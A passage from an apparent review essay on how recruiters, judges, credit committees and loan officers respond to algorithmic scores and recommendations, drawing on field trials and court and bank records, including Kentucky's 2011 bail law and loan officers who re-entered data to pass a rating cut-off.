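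Recruiters gave higher interview scores after AI interviews than after human-led ones, mostly by rating applicants medium instead of low, but then relied less on those scores and more on the language test. This could equally reflect distrust of the AI or sensible caution about a conversation they had not taken part in. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a human, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra offers.

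When a human led the interview, the same recruiter assessed it, which complicates the evidence on incentives. A recruiter who forgot to ask about an applicant's experience then had to judge the applicant on an incomplete conversation, and could mark the applicant down without admitting the mistake. With an AI interview, the recruiter had no performance of their own to defend. The trial changed the interviewer and the recruiter's personal involvement together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the results. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the company after the study ended, and the company had no say in the analysis.

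In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* by Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), the AI also assessed the applicants. The study took place at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the paper's four authors work. Of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs, 1,108 completed a 30 to 40 minute interview with the AI, which then rated each of their skills from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The study randomly assigned each of these 1,108 applicants to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and an automatic résumé score, or to one who also saw the AI's report.

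Recruiters in both groups drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates who turned up. The manager didn't see the AI's report or know which group a candidate came from. With no-shows counted as failures, 46 per cent of the candidates chosen with the report passed, compared with 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points, because the shortlists held only 140 candidates, of whom 108 attended the final interview.

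Recruiters clearly used the report. The candidates they shortlisted had résumé scores about 5.5 points lower than the other group's, but were 25 percentage points more likely to be rated at least "Mid-level" on every skill. The size of each shortlist was fixed in advance, so recruiters could improve their pass rate only by picking better candidates, not by becoming stricter. But each recruiter worked in only one group, so part of the difference could come from one group having more skilled recruiters.

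The recruiters seem to have mostly trusted the AI's ratings without checking them. The report linked to a video and transcript of the interview, but Aka and colleagues say that recruiters on the platform typically don't open them. In this case their trust was mostly deserved. An independent software developer read 60 of the transcripts from a second trial and agreed with the AI 96 per cent of the time about whether an applicant had shown a given skill. However, recruiters who never open the transcripts would not notice if the AI's ratings got worse.

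### When there are too many files to read

The second trial had more applicants. Aka and colleagues advertised one junior engineering job, and 34,493 people applied. Of these, 25,536 were randomly assigned to a process with an AI interview and the rest to an ordinary one. Only a quarter of those invited to the AI interview completed it. The platform gave a "pass" label to 287 people whose skills, experience and conduct during the interview met a set standard.

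The label was not binding. The recruiter received all 25,536 applications, including those of the 19,133 people who had not done the interview, and could have shortlisted any of them. In practice, recruiters did not consider people who had skipped the interview, and concentrated on those with a pass. In the first trial, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to review each one in detail, which was impossible with 25,000. Recruiters used the label almost as a cut-off, although nobody had ordered them to.

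The shortlist was again somewhat better. Of the 35 finalists chosen with the AI's help, 19 passed the manager's interview, compared with 12 of the 35 chosen without it. A gap of seven people could be due to chance. Recruiters in the AI group also had more applicants to choose from, which might account for a few percentage points of the difference.

This trial provides little evidence about wrong rejections because the manager met only the finalists, so nobody knows how many of the 19,133 would have passed. After accounting for résumé score and background, Aka and colleagues found that an applicant's predicted chance of passing the AI interview did not help explain who dropped out. The dropouts, whom nobody considered, were therefore probably not much weaker than those who stayed.

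Long days of reviewing can also make human judgement worse. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares how a commercial AI and experienced recruiters scored the same recorded interviews. The applicants had answered real job advertisements for programmers, web designers and content creators. Four recruiters each scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, using the same criteria as the AI. They never saw the AI's scores, so the study does not test oversight. Neither the recruiters nor the AI made hiring decisions, and the researchers built the shortlists by ranking the scores.

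A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The later in the day a recruiter had scored an applicant, the less the score predicted whether that applicant had found a new job. Recruiters also gave so many applicants the same score that the cut-offs for the top 10 per cent and the top 25 per cent were identical. An employer could not have used these scores to pick out only the best tenth.

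Recruiters' marks for an applicant's first answer had correlations above 0.8 with their marks for the other four, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Avery and colleagues take this as a sign that recruiters formed an early impression and stuck to it. Some correlation is expected because good candidates tend to give several good answers, but the recruiters' later marks added almost nothing to the prediction of who would find work, which supports the early-impression explanation.

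The recruiters received a fixed wage, so they earned no more for scoring accurately. A bonus might have encouraged them to use more of the scale or to rest before scoring another interview. Avery and colleagues did not test this, but much larger bonuses had little effect on the students in Nairobi.

The size of the AI's advantage is less certain than the paper suggests. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later, compared with about 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When the analysis included both scores, the recruiters' added almost no predictive power, but the difference between the two was only weakly significant. Both were poor predictors. The AI's scores explained about 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' explained less than 1 per cent.

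The study has an advantage that is rare in selection research, because LinkedIn shows what happened to applicants whatever their score, including those an employer would have rejected. But finding a job somewhere is not the same as doing the advertised job well. Most of the largest American companies also use this AI tool, and if some of them used it to assess these same applicants, its scores would partly predict later decisions made with the same tool.

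The recruiters and the AI would have chosen noticeably different people. Men made up 63 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 per cent of the AI's. A recruiter who received the AI's list would therefore have had much to disagree with, and her response might well have depended on who would ask her to explain it.

### Scores as a check on the reviewer

A score can also change how hard reviewers work, because other people can compare it with the reviewers' decisions. Paravisini and Schoar (2013) tested this in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, a trial with a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Committees of bank staff decided on loan applications using the information loan officers had gathered on each business. The trial randomised whether a committee also received a credit score.

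Committees with a score resolved more applications themselves and passed fewer up to managers, and the bank's lending became more profitable. Committees also worked harder and decided more cases when they had not yet seen a score but expected one later. Information in the score could explain the first results, but not the effect of expecting a score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores give committees a stronger incentive to use the information they already have.

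This is the opposite of Dell'Acqua's prediction, in which a good score lets the reviewer stop reading the file. The order of events may explain the difference. Dell'Acqua's reviewer sees the score first and can skip the work, while a committee that expects a score later has to form its own view first and will look careless if the score reveals something it missed in the file. Almog's freelancers also answered first, but they grew reluctant to change their answers when an employer could see them do so. A bank that wanted the benefit without the stubbornness could check whether the committee had used the evidence in the file, rather than count how often it changed its mind.

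Child-protection workers face a harder version of the problem, because wrongly leaving a family alone can lead to an injured child and a public inquiry. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial that randomised whether teams screening reports of possible abuse or neglect could see an algorithm's risk score. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the teams had the tool. The benefit seems to have come from combining the score with what the teams knew about the allegation, since they did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

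### Comparing the reviewers' incentives

The reviewers in these trials worked under quite different pressures:

| Reviewers | Workload | What could reveal a poor decision |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers | Rising applications, fewer test scores | Little, since no answer is agreed to be right |
| Customer service recruiters | AI interviews reportedly took twice as long to review | Hires who never start or soon leave |
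| Recruiters for technical jobs | At most 266 candidates in one trial, thousands in the other | Finalists who fail the manager's interview |
| Recruiters scoring recorded interviews | About 250 interviews in 15 days | Nothing that affected their pay |
| Bail judges | Short hearings | Misconduct after release |
| Credit committees | Could pass hard cases to a manager | A score that contradicts their decision |

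The recruiters relied heavily on the AI's report, while the admissions officers gave their scores little weight. Different incentives may not explain this gap, because the report also provided more new information than the scores did. Only the recruiters' choices faced an early test, in the manager's interview. But the report contained evidence about skills that no résumé could show, while the admissions score only summarised the officers' own files and the university's past habits. Even reviewers with identical incentives should have paid more attention to the report.

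The comparison between the two trials at micro1 is a little more convincing, because the platform and the type of report stayed the same while the number of applications per recruiter rose roughly a hundredfold. Recruiters read every application in the first trial and relied on a pass label in the second, but the jobs were different and the first trial had no pass label. A fair test would give all recruiters the same kind of report and randomly assign each of them either 200 or 2,000 files.

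Blame is the hardest pressure to isolate, because no trial here varied how much of it a reviewer would face. Judges and child-protection workers both have reason to fear a visible mistake, yet the judges' decisions changed little overall and the child-protection teams' results improved. The teams discussed cases together, while each judge decided alone and in public, and their algorithms predicted different things. Any of these differences could matter more than blame.

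Only the credit committee trial comes close to testing incentives, because it randomised whether committees expected a score that could make their work look bad. But the bank did not change pay or the penalty for a bad loan. The warehouse firm could go further by installing its log of recommendations and decisions in a randomly chosen half of its branches, while keeping the software the same everywhere. Comparing overrides between the two groups would show whether reputation or blame mattered more to the managers. To learn whether the managers' decisions had also improved, the firm would have to hire a few of the applicants they wanted to reject.

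## Court and detention records

A new law or an approaching election can change what a judge stands to lose while the algorithm stays the same, and court records show how judges decided before and after. These changes are useful to researchers because courts are unlikely to randomise how much blame their judges face. The records cover thousands of cases with real consequences for defendants and judges. But they don't contain the judges' reasons, and a law that changes judges' incentives often changes other things at the same time.

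### A recommendation added to a known risk level

The Kentucky law of 2011 comes closest to changing only the recommendation. Albright studied it using about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, while the state's risk checklist stayed the same. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee phoned a judge to describe the defendant and the alleged offence, and could also mention the risk level. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

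From 8 June 2011 the caller had to give the risk level, and the new recommendation of release without money bail applied at low risk (0 to 5 points on the checklist) and moderate risk (6 to 13), but not at high risk (14 to 24). The recommendation covered about 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent.

Albright first used difference-in-differences. She measured how much release without money bail rose among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants after the law, then subtracted the change among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This gave an increase of about 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31 per cent, so judges made these lenient decisions about one and a half times as often.

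The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. They followed similar trends beforehand, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data because Kentucky had revised its checklist in March. The law, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed who came before a judge, so she excluded those offences.

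Her second method, difference-in-discontinuities, compares defendants just above and just below a cut-off. A defendant with 13 points has almost the same predicted risk as one with 14, but the law recommended release without money bail only for the first. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant this kind of release to defendants just below the cut-off.

The recommendation can't explain all of that gap. Judges heard only the level, not the points, so a defendant with 13 points was "moderate" and one with 14 was "high". Defendants just above the cut-off were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, or about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate among defendants with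 14 points.

In the remaining cases, judges had not heard or used the risk level before June 2011, so the law introduced the level and the recommendation together. The records don't show what callers and judges discussed, so Albright estimated how common these cases were from the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. The law made the same recommendation for both levels, so the gap between them should have stayed the same if judges had always used the levels.

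| Gap in release without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low v moderate risk (5 v 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate v high risk (13 v 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The gap between low and moderate risk was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in 7.9/9.9, or about 80 per cent, of cases. Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation, and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" for a borderline defendant. The level was new in a fifth of cases, so

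6.2 = *R* + 0.2*L*.

*L* is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, which is its value if previous convictions explain none of the old gap. *R* therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is Albright's main result, a rise of 30 to 40 per cent in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off.

The lower end depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure, which comes from a short period before the law. If judges had used the level in only half of cases, the same calculation could not rule out that the recommendation had no effect.

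In another check, which doesn't rely on that figure, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors on the checklist, about 7 per cent of cases. A judge could tell from the description alone that they were low risk, so hearing the risk level gave the judge no new information. Before the law, judges released 66 per cent of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised that by about 15 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges.

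Judges continued to demand money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The law had even less effect on who left jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Many of the defendants whom judges stopped asking for money would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

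### Blame, deference or having to give a reason

Albright argues that judges followed the recommendation because it shielded them from blame. But they may instead have done so because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because overriding the recommendation required them to give a reason.

Her comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because under all of them judges would become more lenient where the law recommends leniency and stay the same where it doesn't. In an abstract of her paper on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright claims more cautiously that recommendations changed "the cost of certain decisions". That would be true whether judges feared blame, disliked defying the legislature or wanted to avoid explaining themselves.

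Judges ignored the recommendation too often for simple deference to be a good explanation, since a judge who felt bound by the legislature's wishes would have followed the recommendation far more than half the time. But some judges may have felt bound while others did not, or a judge may have given the legislature's view some weight without treating it as decisive.

To give a reason, the judge only had to say a few words to the caller, such as "flight risk". Saving those few seconds could sway only a judge who had little preference about the decision, but this may have been common if judges set money bail largely out of habit.

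The reason itself may have mattered more than the time it took to give, because judges seem to have given up the demands for money bail that were hardest to justify. A judge would struggle to call someone who had never missed a court date a flight risk. Before the law, judges demanded money bail from 34 per cent of people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, and the recommendation cut those demands by over two-fifths. They demanded it from 82 per cent of defendants with 13 points, and the recommendation cut those demands by only about an eighth.

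Blame cover could also produce this pattern. Many judges may have been only slightly too nervous to release the safest defendants, in which case a little protection from blame would have been enough for those defendants but might not have been for riskier ones. A state could learn more by requiring judges in some counties to give a reason for money bail, without giving them a recommendation. If those judges became just as lenient, blame cover would look much less important.

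### Black and white defendants

Kentucky's recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In a March 2024 draft of her paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had released low- and moderate-risk defendants in the two groups without money bail at similar rates, 31 and 30 per cent.

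After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. Black defendants had somewhat higher risk scores on average, which explains part of this gap. If judges had always followed the recommendation and never released high-risk defendants without money bail, the difference in scores would have produced a gap of 3.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. Only a small part seems to have come from individual judges overriding the recommendation more readily when the defendant was Black. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

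Kentucky's counties differ enough in racial makeup to compare judges by the share of their defendants who were Black. In over half of the counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants were Black, while in a handful the share was above 30 per cent. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every additional 10 percentage points in that share.

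Albright suggests that a recommendation may give elected judges less political cover in racially mixed places. If so, this would favour protection from blame over the effort of giving a reason as an explanation, since saying "flight risk" is equally easy everywhere. But the relationship loses statistical significance when she accounts for whether a county is rural, and urban judges may differ from rural ones in ways she couldn't measure. The 2025 version of the paper also omits the race analysis, so the finding would be a poor basis for policy on its own.

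Training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would do little to close a gap that comes mainly from some counties following the recommendation less often than others.

### Rules that changed several things at once

David Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024) examines the removal of release recommendations at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Albright, release rates fell by 50 per cent afterwards. Blame cover predicts a fall, because an officer who released somebody no longer had a recommendation to point to.

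But ICE's risk predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have released fewer people because the algorithm rated them as more dangerous. Deference is also more plausible here than in Kentucky, where judges don't work for the legislature. ICE officers could reasonably have taken the change as a sign that their agency wanted more people detained.

Albright groups *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, with studies that compare decisions made with and without an algorithm. Such a comparison can't separate judges' response to information about risk from their response to advice, or to the protection that advice gave them.

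Albright also cites the study, along with other work, to suggest that judges may respond differently to an algorithm depending on a person's age or social position. Age is a likely source of disagreement because young people tend to reoffend more, which raises their predicted risk, but a judge may regard youth as a reason for mercy. An override for that reason may look like a bad prediction in the records even if the judge predicted the risk correctly.

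Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose work Albright describes, studied cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake still affected the sentences judges gave. This is a cleaner test of a recommendation's influence because a miscalculation changes the recommendation without changing the offence. The findings don't show whether judges followed the recommendations out of caution, out of respect for the guidelines or because they never checked the calculation.

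### Judges facing re-election

An election raises the personal stakes of a judge's decisions without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

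The study covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017 and 38 did not. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that influenced all the judges at once, such as a rise in crime. The two groups' cases were very similar, with felony charges in 43 per cent of each.

The algorithm recommended detention for a fifth of defendants, but Angelova and colleagues report that these judges released 67 per cent of them over the whole period. The judges released 88 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They could therefore have become much stricter before an election.

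Scrutiny led the freelancers in Almog's study to override more recommendations, as the reputation model predicts, but it led the judges to override fewer recommendations to detain, as the blame model predicts. If a judge released somebody against a recommendation, an opponent could use the decision against the judge in an election campaign.

The judges may not have paid more attention to the algorithm. A judge who simply became stricter would first detain the people she considered most dangerous, and the algorithm would have recommended detention for many of them. Whether or not the judges paid more attention to the algorithm, they had become less willing to release people.

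If judges had become more discerning, misconduct should have fallen for a given number of releases. Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct and conclude that scrutiny from competitive partisan elections won't make judges use algorithms more effectively. But the misconduct figures are a weak test. Suppose judges released 10 percentage points fewer of the high-risk defendants, and 30 per cent of the extra people detained would have committed misconduct. Because high-risk defendants are only a fifth of the total, misconduct across all defendants would fall by 0.6 percentage points. The 17 judges together heard only about 170 high-risk cases a quarter, too few to detect such a small change reliably.

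The return to normal after the election is more persuasive, because judges who had learned during the campaign when to trust the algorithm would have had good reason to keep applying that knowledge. Instead, a high-risk defendant's chance of release depended partly on how close the arrest was to an election.

### Judges who override well

Whether fewer overrides are a loss depends on how good the overrides are. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the quality of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the United States to use a risk assessment for bail.

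A strict judge can have a good record without good judgement, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. This separates how well a judge chooses whom to release from how lenient she is.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Other judges' decisions help to estimate this. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants, but some judges released more of them than others.

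In an invented example, a strict judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release them, and 12 per cent of those she releases commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90 per cent of the same group, and the misconduct rate is 13 per cent. Extending this trend to a judge who releases the whole group gives an estimate of 14 per cent for the algorithm. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm and a misconduct rate of 16 per cent has done two percentage points worse.

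Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cut-offs to match each judge's release rate. The method assumes that the line also holds for people whom even lenient judges detain, and those people may be unusual. The results were similar when the researchers changed the shape of the line, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for everybody else.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (15 per cent) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions.

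The better judges would be hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and included both strict and lenient judges. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the records. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background.

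The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed this imitation of their decisions, so they must have been using other useful information. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, which suggests that whatever else they considered mostly added noise.

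The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Financial resources matter because judges who set money bail without knowing what defendants can afford release risky people who can pay and detain safe people who can't.

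Weaker judges also reacted more strongly to bad news. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in later cases, with no detectable change in misconduct at a given release rate. Angelova and colleagues regard this as an overreaction to an event that has little bearing on the next defendant. Albright notes that the reaction could also reflect fear of blame, since a prominent failure may increase public scrutiny of lenient judges.

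A judge can seem worse at assessing risk than she is if her threshold for release keeps changing. Suppose that defendants' risk of misconduct is spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent, and that a judge can rank them perfectly. If she always releases the safest 80 per cent, 20 per cent of those she releases will commit misconduct. If she is nervous half the time and releases only the safest 60 per cent, but releases everybody the rest of the time, her average release rate is still 80 per cent, but the misconduct rate rises to about 21 per cent. Even this extreme variation explains only about half of the average gap of 2.4 points, so most of the judges' poor performance probably has other causes.

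The study evaluates overrides only by misconduct. That is reasonable for bail in this city, where the law allowed judges to consider nothing else, but it would be less fair to a judge in Virginia who showed mercy to a young offender.

A court that banned overrides of the algorithm would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also lose the useful overrides its best judges make. To let only those judges override, it would have to calculate each judge's record over many cases, because age, politics and experience would do little to identify them. Few employers could use this method, since it requires many reviewers who assess similar applicants but accept different proportions of them.

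## Records from employers, lenders and welfare offices

Most employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, but they can compare the performance of the people their managers hired. Hoffman, Kahn and Li used this comparison to examine whether managers who often overrode a job test knew something that the test didn't measure.

### Managers who overrode a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied recruiters at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. About half were green and a fifth were red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The records cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 recruiters.

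Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median stay was 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Once a site adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer.

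A manager made an exception when she hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Some managers had more opportunity to do this than others, so Hoffman and colleagues divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number she could have made. Suppose the warehouse manager has four green applicants, four yellow and two red, and hires three people. If she takes two greens and a yellow, she has hired the yellow ahead of the two remaining greens, which counts as two exceptions. The most she could have made is 18, by taking both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 2/18, or 11 per cent. The average rate in the records was 22 per cent.

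Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to interpret these rates. A manager's payoff from hiring somebody is

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm and *b* is something else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby. The weight she gives it is *k*. An honest mistake, such as too much faith in her own interviewing, can also enter through *b*. The interview gives her a rough idea of *a* that the test lacks. She makes more exceptions if that idea is more precise, and also if *k* is larger.

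Knowledge and bias both lead to exceptions, but they have opposite effects on the quality of hires. Suppose greens stay 120 days on average and yellows 108. A manager who learns in an interview that a yellow will stay 150 days gains the firm 30 days by choosing him over an average green, but a manager who picks an average yellow because he supports the manager's football team loses the firm 12 days. If managers made exceptions only because of what they knew, those who made more exceptions should have had hires who stayed longer.

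Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average had hires who stayed 6 or 7 per cent less time than other managers' hires at the same site. This held when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who hired similar shares of applicants from similar pools. They also estimated that the test lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at a site one standard deviation above that.

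A manager might have had good reason to pass over the greens if that month's were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this, because some applicants who were passed over one month were hired from the same pool later. Greens hired later stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when managers had chosen a red first, as the greens and yellows hired later stayed 14 and 12 per cent longer than the red, respectively.

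The records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned her down looks as if she overrode the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, was no higher among people hired by managers who made more exceptions.

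Hoffman and colleagues attribute the shorter stays to bias or mistaken beliefs, but recruiters' targets could have the same effect. They had no systematic data on how the firms rewarded recruiters, although a manager at the testing company told them that targets and incentives were common. A recruiter who has to fill a post by Friday may choose a yellow applicant who can start on Monday over a green one who has to give two weeks' notice. She probably won't supervise him, and if he leaves after a month, replacing him may count towards her next target. A firm could test whether incentives matter by rewarding recruiters for hires who stay six months and seeing whether they make fewer exceptions.

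The result also doesn't justify banning exceptions, because it comes from comparing managers who made many with managers who made fewer. Even a manager with a poor overall record may make a few exceptions for good reasons. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit the number of exceptions instead, and warn that managers' private knowledge may be more valuable in skilled jobs than in the routine work they studied.

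### Recruiters who looked at the algorithm's list first

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines whether human reviewers reduce or increase an algorithm's bias towards men at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has chosen 100 candidates for them to see first, and they can use or skip this list.

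Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for available men, so a ratio of 1 means that recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top choices, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Contacted after a manual search only | 0.81 |
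| Contacted when recruiters checked the list first | 0.85 |
| – those from the algorithm's list | 0.79 |
| – those from the manual search that followed | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the algorithm's list of candidates corrected some of its imbalance, and their later manual searches were the most balanced of all. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the list improved those searches.

That conclusion is doubtful because recruiters chose when to check the list, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy looked. An electrician's job will lead to a lower ratio than a receptionist's whatever the recruiter does. The algorithm's top choices had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The algorithm's choices were therefore about 0.03 more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters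 checked. The recruiters' own choices differed by 0.04 between the same two groups, and the mix of vacancies could account for most of that.

Workload may have affected the results too. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this as one reason the ratios varied from month to month. They also found that balance improved as recruiters moved from viewing candidates to contacting them, which they attribute to closer scrutiny. But they did not test whether the same recruiters made less balanced choices when busier.

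The recruiters had little to lose by contacting more women. They could see what share of the people they contacted responded positively, and this share was almost unrelated to the gender ratio. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the records can't show whether the more balanced lists led to better hires.

### Loan officers who changed the inputs

Jobindex's recruiters could ignore their algorithm, but the loan officers studied by Berg, Puri and Rocholl couldn't override theirs when it rejected an application. The algorithm, used at a large European bank, rated each consumer loan application from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected any rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could, however, change the information they had entered and ask for a new rating.

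*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a bank whose loan officers had good reason to get loans approved. They earned a fee for every loan and a bonus of up to 25 per cent of their salary. Their pay depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week. It checked a random sample of documents after lending, so an officer who entered false figures ran some risk of getting caught.

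In one case from May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the application failed with a rating of 12. The officer raised the income to €1,950, cut the debts to €10,000 and got an 11. When they raised the debts to €19,000, the application failed again, so they put them back to €10,000 and approved the loan.

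The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, in which the officer had followed the computer's decision. But a little-used risk system had saved every attempt, and most officers didn't know about it. It contained 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications. Officers made more attempts when the first rating had just missed the cut-off:

| Period | Cut-off | Average attempts, first rating at the cut-off | Average attempts, first rating one step worse |
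|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

The change of cut-off makes the evidence much stronger. In January 2009 the bank tightened its standards because of the financial crisis but left the officers' targets unchanged. The jump in attempts then moved from applicants rated 15 to those rated 12, who would have passed a month earlier. If officers had made the extra attempts because applicants rated 15 had more complicated finances, the jump should have stayed mainly at 15.

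To test whether officers were only correcting honest mistakes, Berg and colleagues looked at which borrowers defaulted within a year. Before the change, among borrowers who passed with a rating of exactly 14, 7.1 per cent defaulted if the officer had made one or two attempts, and 12.2 per cent if the officer had made more. After the change, the figures at the new cut-off were 7.8 and 10.1 per cent. There was no such difference at ratings further from the cut-off. Defaults were also more common when the attempts came in quick succession or when the officer had reduced the debts or expenses recorded for the customer. It is easier to leave out debts or expenses than to invent income.

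An altered rating costs the bank twice, because the bank lends to somebody it meant to refuse and charges them an interest rate meant for a safer customer. In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers who were performing poorly altered more information towards the end of the year.

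All the officers had volume-based pay, so the study can't show how they would have behaved on a fixed salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied an experiment in which a bank moved loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31 per cent more loans, the loans were 15 per cent larger, and the default rate rose by 28 per cent. This fits the threshold rule, under which a reward for each acceptance makes a reviewer accept riskier people.

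The warehouse manager could use the same trick if she entered applicants' details herself. She could change two years' experience to three to turn a "reject" into a "hire", then follow the new recommendation. The firm's log of recommendations and decisions would show no overrides. The firm could catch her only if the log also kept every earlier version of the inputs.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

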